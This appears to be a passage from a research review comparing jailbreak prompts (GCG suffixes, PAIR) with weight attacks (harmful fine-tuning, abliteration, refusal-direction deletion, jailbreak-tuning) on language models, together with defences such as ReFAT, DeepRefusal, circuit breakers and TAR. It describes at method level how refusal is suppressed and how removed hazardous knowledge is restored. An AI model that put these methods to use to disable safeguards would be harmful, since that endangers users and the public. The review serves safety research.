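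Training on harmful examples lowered the score for "Sorry" as the answer's first word by 10.3, while persona training lowered it by 5.1. Probabilities depend on the exponential of these scores, so even a fall of 5.1 makes "Sorry" about 160 times less likely relative to a word whose score hasn't changed. Both attacks raised the scores of compliant openings by about 4 on average. Persona training therefore worked mainly by strengthening the alternatives to refusal, which measuring the refusal signal alone would miss.

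Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal harmfulness signal, which they extracted from the last token of the user's message. The signal that Leong and colleagues found fading after layer 19 came from the last token of the whole prompt, where the model mainly represents its decision to refuse. The two findings may be compatible, because training on harmful examples could weaken the decision to refuse without preventing the model from recognising harm.

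### Avoiding the weight change made by safety training

Another way to connect the two attacks is to ask what safety training changed in the weights and whether an adversarial prompt avoids that change. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied this using small transformers and an artificial language. Each input combined a task with text to perform it on, and only the combination determined whether the input was unsafe, much as a request to design something is harmless for a bicycle but not for a bomb. Safety training taught the models to output a special empty token for unsafe combinations.

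If $W$ is the first weight matrix of an MLP before safety training and $\Delta W$ the change that training makes, the layer computes

$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

Jain and colleagues found that the weight change $\Delta W$ had a large effect on unsafe inputs, where $\Delta W x$ was large, and almost none on safe ones, where it was close to zero. They also found that the output of $\Delta W$ lay mostly in directions that $W$ hardly used, which separated the activations of unsafe inputs from those of safe ones. Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed a similar separation, and their weight changes had a similar structure.

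The researchers then attacked the artificial-language models by mixing safe and unsafe tasks, using task tokens that safety training hadn't covered, or appending free vectors optimised by gradient descent. In the successful attacks, $\Delta W x$ was about as small as for safe inputs, and stronger attacks produced activations closer to those of safe inputs. For such an input, the layer's output is almost the same as it would be without $\Delta W$ in the weights.

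The researchers also changed the weights directly by scaling $\Delta W$. Reducing it towards zero brought the activations of safe and unsafe inputs closer together. Increasing it beyond its trained size made a model with supervised safety training more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs. In this artificial setting, then, a prompt that avoids $\Delta W$ disables, for one input, the same part of the layer that removing $\Delta W$ from the weights disables for all inputs.

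However, real fine-tuning attacks don't have to remove $\Delta W$, the change made by safety training. Chen and colleagues found that brief fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the weights less than 1% of the distance back to the base model. This leaves most of $\Delta W$ in place, so the fine-tuning must prevent refusal by counteracting a small part of $\Delta W$ or by changing how the model uses $\Delta W$'s output. Jain and colleagues didn't test harmful fine-tuning. Their optimised attacks used free vectors instead of text, so their results don't show whether GCG suffixes avoid $\Delta W$ in a chat model.

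### More than one refusal direction

These comparisons are harder to interpret if refusal depends on several features. Two attacks could both lower the usual refusal signal but affect other features differently, or an attack could leave the usual signal unchanged and suppress a different one.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal. Adding such a direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and deleting it had to make the model answer harmful ones while changing little else. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found whole cones of directions that did this. A cone contains every combination of its basis vectors $b_i$ with weights that aren't negative:

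$$r = \sum_i \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the directions worked poorly as the dimension increased.

Directions at right angles to each other can still depend on each other. Deleting one leaves the other unchanged at that point in the model, but can change it at later layers if they compute the second direction from the first. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this, so they set a stricter test of independence, in which deleting either direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this test. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting four or more of these together produced harmful answers more often than deleting the standard refusal direction alone.

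They also checked whether a prompt could suppress one of the new directions, independent of the standard one, by adding a term to GCG's loss that rewarded doing so. The resulting suffixes greatly reduced the direction's signal and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as deleting the direction did. A suffix can therefore lower more than one refusal signal, but the result doesn't show that ordinary suffixes do so. Nor does it show that the suppression caused the successes, because the loss still included GCG's usual target of a compliant opening.

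In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing information and of requests beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of the directions made the model refuse more requests of all kinds, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording, such as whether the model cited harm or said it wasn't human.

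They conclude that the directions work as a single control for how much a model refuses. This is partly because the directions overlap, so adding 100 units of one also adds 40 to 60 units along another. The reported results also come from steering so strong that the models refused nearly all requests, which makes differences between the directions hard to detect.

Deleting the directions gave a different picture. The table shows how many refusals became answers on a common test pool.

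| Deleted direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary unsafe requests | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| From a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Joad and colleagues take the success of the mixed direction as evidence that the different kinds of refusal have a common core. However, they write that deleting the safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left 30% to 50% of some other kinds in place. That result is hard to reconcile with the low figures in the table unless the test pool contained few ordinary safety requests.

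Kabir and Tiganj's results suggest that refusing harmful requests is partly separate from refusing to accept nonexistent things. Abliteration made Llama 3.1 answer harmful requests but didn't make it accept more nonexistent things, whereas reward training did both. They then trained the reward-trained Llama for 50 more steps, rewarding it for admitting what it couldn't do. Its acceptance of nonexistent things fell from 97% to 2%, but it still answered 76% of harmful requests. Reward training therefore seems to change a broader tendency to comply than abliteration does.

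Multiple directions could also explain why restoring one didn't repair the supervised models. If supervised fine-tuning had weakened several refusal features, the model might have needed all of them restored. General damage to the model could produce the same result.

### Measuring prompts and weight changes together

Few studies have used the same tools to measure both prompt attacks and weight changes. Zhao and colleagues come closest, finding a harmfulness signal that often survived both GCG suffixes and harmful fine-tuning. But the two attacks may still differ in how they stop that signal from causing refusal.

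*TrojanPraise* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning attack and also applies its measures to GCG and two other prompt attacks. It scores whether the model still understands a request and whether the model treats the request as benign, and reports that both were true for successful prompts. This conflicts with the finding that suffixes often leave the harmfulness signal high. The benignness score and the harmfulness signal may capture different things, and the test of prompts used only 20 harmful requests.

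*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* argues that models use a common mechanism to write many kinds of harmful response. If so, two attacked models may have the same features active while writing harmful answers, even if the attacks disabled different refusal features. To find out whether the attacks prevent refusal in the same way, researchers have to compare the features that normally cause refusal, before the answer begins.

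No published experiment appears to compare the features that suffixes and weight attacks disable in one model and then restore those features. Researchers could run one with existing methods. They would optimise GCG suffixes against an open chat model and attack copies of it with abliteration, supervised fine-tuning and reward training. They would compare the attacks only on requests that the original model refuses and every attack makes it answer. The fine-tuned copies would also need to perform about as well as the original on ordinary tasks, so that general damage couldn't explain the differences.

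For each request, the researchers would measure harmfulness at the end of the user's message and several independent refusal directions at the end of the template. If the message includes a suffix, they would need to measure harmfulness after it. Comparing successful suffixes with failed and random ones would show which changes accompany success and which come from adding any unusual text.

Researchers could test a suffix with the same patch that Kabir and Tiganj used on weight attacks. The activation $h'$ would come from the request with the suffix and $h$ from the plain request, both at the same template token. The researchers would restore directions only to their original levels, first one at a time and then several together. They would also apply patches of the same size to harmless requests, to check that the patches didn't make the model refuse everything. If restoring the same directions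 brought back refusal both under a suffix and after fine-tuning, both attacks would depend on suppressing the same features. If it worked only for the suffix, fine-tuning would have changed other features or how later layers respond to them.

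## Does a model's resistance to one attack carry over to the other?

Resistance to one attack carries over partly to the other. Training a model to withstand interference with its activations often makes it harder to attack through prompts, but defences against adversarial prompts have so far offered little protection against determined fine-tuning. Success rates for the two kinds of attack can also be correlated across models, which is useful for safety testing but doesn't establish that the attacks share a mechanism.

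### Predicting one attack from another

Che and colleagues tried eleven attacks on the same 65 models. They made 64 of these by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and saving eight versions from each method's training run, then added one published model. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. Here the knowledge was hazardous biology, and they measured how much of it remained with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test.

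Five attacks manipulated the prompt: GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, a variant of PAIR and a handwritten prompt. The other six tampered with the model. One shifted its embeddings, one shifted its later activations, one pruned it, and three fine-tuned it in different ways. An attack's success was the number of points it added to the test score. The table shows test scores for the best version from each of five of the methods, along with a standard rating of conversation quality out of 10. Random guessing scores about 25% on the test.

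| Unlearning method | How it works | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| ELM | imitates a model that lacks the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | disrupts activations on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | turns those activations in unrelated directions | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
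| PB&J | removes directions that the knowledge depends on | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |
| TAR | trains against simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The best prompt recovered 2 points with rerouting and 14 with ELM, while tampering with the weights restored most of the lost knowledge in both. Testing only with prompts would therefore have made rerouting look much safer than ELM. TAR was the only method that resisted tampering, but its models could barely hold a conversation.

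Tampering worked better as a cautious upper estimate of how well prompt attacks would do. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two adversarial fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private prompt attack that the researchers who built the defences hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

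But the prompt attacks may not have been run at full strength. GCG ran for 10 to 50 steps, compared with 500 in its original settings. That still took at least 5,120 forward passes, while the paper lists no more than 16 for fine-tuning. The paper says all its fine-tuning attacks finished within 16 steps, but its list of settings includes runs of 50. On six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 harmless biology texts restored more than 25 points. A longer suffix search might have beaten fine-tuning on more of the models, though it would have had to close a large gap on the ones in the table.

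Some tampering attacks also helped predict which models would be vulnerable to prompts. Gains from shifted embeddings, shifted activations, pruning and harmless fine-tuning all correlated with gains from prompts, but only pruning and harmless fine-tuning correlated with gains from the private attack. Che and colleagues predicted the worst result from any prompt attack using the results of four other attacks. Including tampering among the four raised the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Tampering didn't help predict the average prompt attack, because the prompt attacks already predicted one another well.

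### Why success rates can move together

Che and colleagues arranged the gains in a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack, then looked for a few patterns that would reproduce most of it. This is principal component analysis. If $A_{ij}$ is the gain from attack $j$ on model $i$, measured from that attack's average, three components give the approximation

$$A_{ij} \approx u_{i1}v_{1j} + u_{i2}v_{2j} + u_{i3}v_{3j}$$

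Each $v$ is a pattern across attacks, and each $u$ is the strength of that pattern in one model. Three components explained 89% of the variation. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

A simpler possible explanation for such a result is that unlearning lowered some models' scores more than others'. Suppose the original model scores 70% and three unlearned versions score 60%, 45% and 25%. An attack that restores everything gains 10, 25 and 45 points, and one that restores half of what was lost gains 5, 12.5 and 22.5. The gains are perfectly correlated and one component explains them all, even if one attack reteaches the facts and the other finds a prompt that brings them out. The 65 models differ a great deal in how much they lost because they include successive versions from the same training runs. The analysis gives less weight to versions that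 unlearned badly, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The 89% figure may also hold much better for some attacks than for others. Che and colleagues centred the gains but apparently didn't rescale them, so attacks whose gains vary widely count for more. Fine-tuning produced gains of 30 points or more on most of the methods, while the best prompts often gained one or two points. Three components could therefore account for most of the total variation without explaining the prompt attacks well.

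The first component separates the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from all the others. Correlations between pairs of attacks show a similar division. Prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, while tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations, both with prompt attacks and with one another. Che and colleagues interpret this as evidence that tampering works through different mechanisms, which is hard to reconcile with their reading of the three components. Harmless fine-tuning and pruning behaved most like the prompt attacks that use no gradients. "Weight attacks" may be too broad a category for prediction, since lightly disturbing the weights seems to expose different weaknesses from training on the forbidden material.

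The evidence above concerns knowledge that developers tried to remove. For refusal, Che and colleagues tested nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight aligned and one trained to comply with everything. Three components explained 96% of the variation in attack success, but success under tampering didn't reliably predict success under the best prompt attack. With nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

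The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because nine models can differ along at most eight components. Attacks also have little room to raise compliance in the model that already complies with everything, and one such outlier can make attacks appear to vary together. However, success under the tampering attacks also correlated well with success under Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack. Fine-tuning again beat the best of the five single-turn prompts in every model except the one that had no refusal to remove.

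### Combining a prompt with fine-tuning

If prompts and fine-tuning weaken the same safeguard, using both might work better than using either alone. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak-Tuning* on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and on two open models. They compared jailbreak prompts on an unmodified model, fine-tuning on plain harmful examples, and jailbreak-tuning, in which the harmful training examples contain a jailbreak prompt and the attacker uses the same prompt after training. StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

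The prompts had limited effect on unmodified models, and adding them after plain harmful fine-tuning produced only part of jailbreak-tuning's effect. With prompts that stress helpfulness over caution, jailbreak-tuning reached scores close to the maximum on nearly every model. The gain is therefore more than the sum of two separate attacks. It requires including the prompt in training, where the model apparently learns to treat it as a signal to comply.

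Prompts that were stronger jailbreaks on their own also tended to make jailbreak-tuning more effective. Murphy and colleagues see this as a link between weaknesses in the input and weaknesses in the weights, but caution that they had few data points, especially for prompts that worked well alone. Some of the correlation could also come from StrongREJECT, which scores the quality of an answer as well as compliance. A prompt that makes the model answer in cipher, for example, could lower the quality both before and after fine-tuning, so both scores would fall for a reason unrelated to refusal.

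Another of their results suggests that the prompt doesn't have to be a jailbreak. On GPT-4o, fine-tuning on harmful examples alone scored about 0.35, but adding an innocent style instruction to those examples raised the score to 0.7 or more. Such an instruction doesn't get past refusal by itself. Only about 2% of the training examples were harmful, so any phrase that appears only in those examples may help the model distinguish them and learn a separate response to them. Murphy and colleagues say they have no complete explanation, and meaningless trigger words didn't help consistently on the open models.

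Data from a later benchmark fit this account. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied jailbreak-tuning to 21 open models using only harmful training data, so there were no harmless examples to distinguish from harmful ones. The version that stresses helpfulness had the highest average score, 0.84, just above the 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning. Versions with trigger words or style instructions scored slightly lower than ordinary fine-tuning, at 0.79 and 0.76. If jailbreak prompts and weight changes strongly reinforced each other's effect on refusal, one would expect a bigger advantage here, although scores this high leave limited room for one.

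### Training against attacks inside the model

Defences allow a more direct test, because researchers can train a model against one attack and then try another. In adversarial training, the developer simulates attacks during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. If $A$ is the set of simulated attacks and $\ell(\theta, x, a)$ is the loss on a refusal when attack $a$ accompanies the harmful request $x$, the aim is

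$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a \in A}\, \ell(\theta, x, a)\Big]$$

Resistance carries over if the loss also stays low for attacks outside $A$. Finding the inner maximum takes the most compute. R2D2, an early method, fills $A$ with prompts found by GCG and needs about 2,566 forward passes for every one in ordinary fine-tuning. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) shifts the embeddings instead, and latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts the residual stream. Both can follow a gradient directly, so they need only 11 forward passes for every one in ordinary fine-tuning.

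*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search with a single fixed attack, deleting the refusal direction. Its method, ReFAT, removes this direction from the residual stream on some of the harmful training requests and teaches the model to refuse without it. The direction can move as the weights change, so ReFAT recalculates it every four training steps. Half of the training data consists of harmless requests with helpful answers.

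Their justification was that prompt attacks have much the same effect as deleting the direction. They collected successful prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks on three models. On average, all four moved the activations in roughly the opposite direction to refusal. Yu and colleagues then set the component along the refusal direction back to its average on plain harmful requests, which they write as $\bar r$:

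$$h' = h - \hat r \hat r^\top h + \bar r$$

Restoring it sharply reduced the success of all four attacks. This experiment tests causation, which Arditi and colleagues' experiment with a single suffix did not, and it covers several kinds of prompt. Some doubt remains, because the edit might bring back refusal even if a prompt had worked in some other way.

The "refusal feature" in ReFAT may be closer to a harmfulness signal, because Yu and colleagues measured it at the last token of the user's turn, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a harmfulness signal. This would explain why PAIR's prompts suppressed the feature in Yu and colleagues' tests but left the refusal signal active in Chua and colleagues' tests. This explanation fits GCG less well, since GCG suffixes often leave the harmfulness signal high.

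They also argue that deletion is close to the most damaging change an attacker could make to the activations. To check, they ranked refusal directions against 99 random directions of equal length, and those from the last few layers ranked near the top. This is a weak test, because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically has only 1/64 of its length along any direction that matters.

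The table shows how each defence affected Llama 3 8B. The rates are averages over three judge models. "Deletion" means replacing the refusal direction's value, while the model runs, with its average value on harmless requests.

| Training | Simulated attack | No attack | GCG | PAIR | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary refusal training | none | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
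| R2D2 | GCG prompts | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| CAT | shifted embeddings | 7.4% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| LAT | shifted residual stream | 3.3% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | deletion | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

Training models to resist attacks inside the model also made them more resistant to attacks through the prompt. The CAT, LAT and ReFAT models were not trained on GCG suffixes, yet all three resisted GCG better than R2D2, which was. Continuous attacks can reach more states than real tokens can, so training against them may cover many of the states that prompts produce.

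Resistance carried over less strongly to deletion. LAT cut GCG's success rate by two thirds but reduced deletion's only from 53% to 45%. R2D2 did more on Mistral 7B, where deletion's success rate fell from 86% to 45%, although ordinary refusal training had already brought it down to 70%. Scores on tests of knowledge and conversation changed little under any of the defences, so damage to the model probably does not explain these results.

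Training with a single refusal direction, as ReFAT does, did not stop every GCG attack. Some of the suffixes that still worked made the model answer in Italian or slangy English. Yu and colleagues had calculated the direction from ordinary English requests, and they suggest using more varied ones.

### Suffix resistance without deletion resistance, and the reverse

DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also deletes the refusal direction during training, but it chooses layers and token positions at random and finds the direction only once, before training. It combines this with Qi and colleagues' recovery training. The experiments also test each part alone, which helps to separate the weaknesses. The next table gives success rates on Llama 3 8B.

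| Training | Simulated attack | GCG | Prefilling | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.0% | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary refusal training | none | 62.0% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Recovery training | harmful openings | 50.0% | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Deletion training | deletion | 50.0% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepRefusal | deletion and harmful openings | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| LAT | shifted residual stream | 2.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
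| Circuit breakers | none (redirects harmful states) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

LAT nearly eliminated GCG's successes but left deletion almost as effective as before. Deletion training stopped deletion completely, but GCG still succeeded half the time. If suffixes worked only by suppressing the deleted direction, a model that refuses without that direction should have withstood them. Recovery training alone also left GCG at 50%, and only combining it with deletion training reduced this to 2%, so a suffix may exploit both a fragile refusal signal and the model's dependence on the opening words of its response.

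The GCG rates come from only 100 requests, and GCG's results vary a lot between runs. Even ordinary refusal training appeared to make the model more vulnerable to GCG. The results also conflict with those for ReFAT, which roughly halved GCG's success without any recovery examples. In the DeepRefusal experiments, deletion still succeeded on 75.8% of requests when the direction was recalculated during training, as in ReFAT, while Yu and colleagues reported 10.4%. The two teams used different judges, training data and forms of deletion, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

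Circuit breakers change a model's activations on harmful content until they no longer resemble the originals, rather than teaching the model to refuse. The model then tends to produce gibberish instead of an answer. The representation rerouting that Che and colleagues tested on biology uses the same idea. In the table, the defended model resists every attack, including deletion of the direction that the standard method finds in it. But deleting the direction found in the original, undefended Llama 3 raised the attack's success rate on the defended model to 48%. A defended model can therefore appear to resist deletion because the attacker looked for the direction in that model instead of the original.

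Some of DeepRefusal's safety comes with a loss of helpfulness. At the chosen setting, the model wrongly refused 28.5% of a set of harmless requests that sound risky, compared with 20% for recovery training alone. Deleting the direction every time in training raised this to 49.5%. The model's conversation score also fell from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10. Even with DeepRefusal, deletion still worked on 37% of requests to Llama 2, and CodeAttack worked on 74% of requests to Mistral.

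### Giving the model several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that ReFAT and DeepRefusal protect one mechanism when the real problem is the lack of a backup. The title borrows a term from engineering, where a fail-closed door stays locked when part of the system breaks. Aligned models contain several refusal directions, but the others evidently don't take over when the main one fails. In four models that Coalson and Hong tested, deleting the main direction was enough to make harmful answers common. Six prompt attacks also weakened the activations' alignment with this direction by up to 83%.

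Their method builds backups in rounds. In round $k$, it finds a direction $r_k$ whose deletion stops the current model refusing. It then removes all the directions found so far and trains the model to refuse without them. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the edit during training is

$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

This is the familiar deletion when there is only one direction, but with more than one it removes every combination of them, so training has to create a refusal mechanism somewhere else. The model also learns to keep its original output probabilities on harmless requests.

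Across five models, the six prompt attacks succeeded on an average of 1.6% of requests, a reduction of 90% to 97% from the undefended models. The defended models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts, the highest share among the methods that resisted attacks well. A model can score well on safety by refusing too much. On Llama 2 7B, for example, ordinary refusal training lowered the average attack success rate to 2.2%, but the share of harmless, risky-sounding requests that the model answered fell from 72% to 30%.

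Redundancy helps most when an attacker has to defeat each mechanism separately. A suffix that draws attention away from the request could, in principle, weaken them all at once, but Coalson and Hong report that the prompt attacks couldn't fully suppress the directions they had trained into the models. An attacker who has the weights is in a better position. Deleting a direction is a projection, so the attacker can build it into the weights, as abliteration does, and could repeat the defender's search, deleting more directions until the model stopped refusing. More rounds of training would make this harder but wouldn't rule it out.

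### Fine-tuning the defended models

Fine-tuning is a harder test, because the attacker can alter the weights that the defence changed. *Beyond Surface Alignment* places it out of scope. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including released versions of Llama 3 8B defended with ReFAT, LAT, circuit breakers and CRL, an extension of circuit breakers. They tried nine tampering attacks on each model, with 40 combinations of settings per attack. They then kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding general-knowledge exam, by no more than a tenth.

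Every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack. CRL's worst score was 0.87, against 0.88 for the undefended Llama 3, and both averaged 0.85 over malicious attacks. Any resistance these defences had gained against prompts didn't stop an attacker who could fine-tune the model and was willing to try different settings.

CRL did help a little against fine-tuning on harmless data, where the average score fell from 0.35 to 0.26. Similarly, in Che and colleagues' results, harmless fine-tuning behaved more like a prompt attack than adversarial fine-tuning did. A defence against prompts might therefore protect somewhat against accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning, but one defence on one model is weak evidence for this.

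The limit on lost accuracy keeps the test from overstating an attack's success. Without it, the version of Qwen 3 8B rated most harmful was one whose exam score had fallen from 59% to 18%, so it complied readily but probably had much less useful help to give. Lost ability can also make a defence look better than it is. TAR, which trains a model to resist simulated fine-tuning attacks, lowered Llama 3's worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, it had already cut the exam score from about 45% to 18%. Some 8 points of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific, convincing answers, so at least part of TAR's apparent safety may be lost ability. Che and colleagues' TAR models showed the same loss of ability in conversation.

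Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves, including TAR, and applied each to three models. Most left the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. The defences did best against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. Once tuned against that attack, a defence called Booster cut the attacked score of Qwen 3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength fine-tuning, models with either of the two defences in this comparison, tuned or untuned, still scored at least 0.82.

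These differences in attack strength help explain why published claims about tamper resistance vary widely. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers proposing such defences often report that they withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while independent testers have found that the best withstand only several hundred.

### From resistant weights to resistant prompts

In theory, resistance to weight changes should carry over to prompts more readily than the reverse, because for any prompt, some weight change can have the same effect on each token. Zhang, He and colleagues' results on classifiers also suggest this. It is hard to test in language models because it is difficult to find one that resists weight changes well enough. TAR came closest in Che and colleagues' biology tests, where the best prompt attack gained only one point against it. That isn't good evidence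 of carry-over, because PB&J, which has no special protection against fine-tuning, resisted prompt attacks equally well and kept the model fluent.

Another approach changes the weights to install refusal. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) did this for LoRA adapters, which people download to turn a general model into a medical or legal specialist. They trained pairs of adapters, one on specialist data alone and one on the same data plus safety examples. Then they trained a separate network, NeWTral, to convert the first kind into the second. NeWTral takes only the weights of a new adapter and outputs a corrected version, with no prompts, example answers or further fine-tuning.

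Across four model families and eight professional fields, the correction cut the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13% and kept about 88% of the specialist knowledge. It also worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public site. Arazzi and colleagues report that the improvement held against two automated jailbreak attacks, so a change computed from the weights alone can give a model some resistance to adversarial prompts.

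This is less clearly a case of resistance carrying over. The base models had no refusal training, so with the unprotected adapters there was no refusal for a jailbreak to overcome. NeWTral added the refusal that ordinary safety training would have added, and applying that training directly still worked better, with 1.4% of harmful requests succeeding. The network could also make adapters safe by moving them all towards one generic safe set of weights, which would erase their expertise. Arazzi and colleagues limited this by adding a second component that sets how strongly each weight matrix is corrected. They do not claim that the repair would withstand a publisher who trains an adapter specifically to defeat it.
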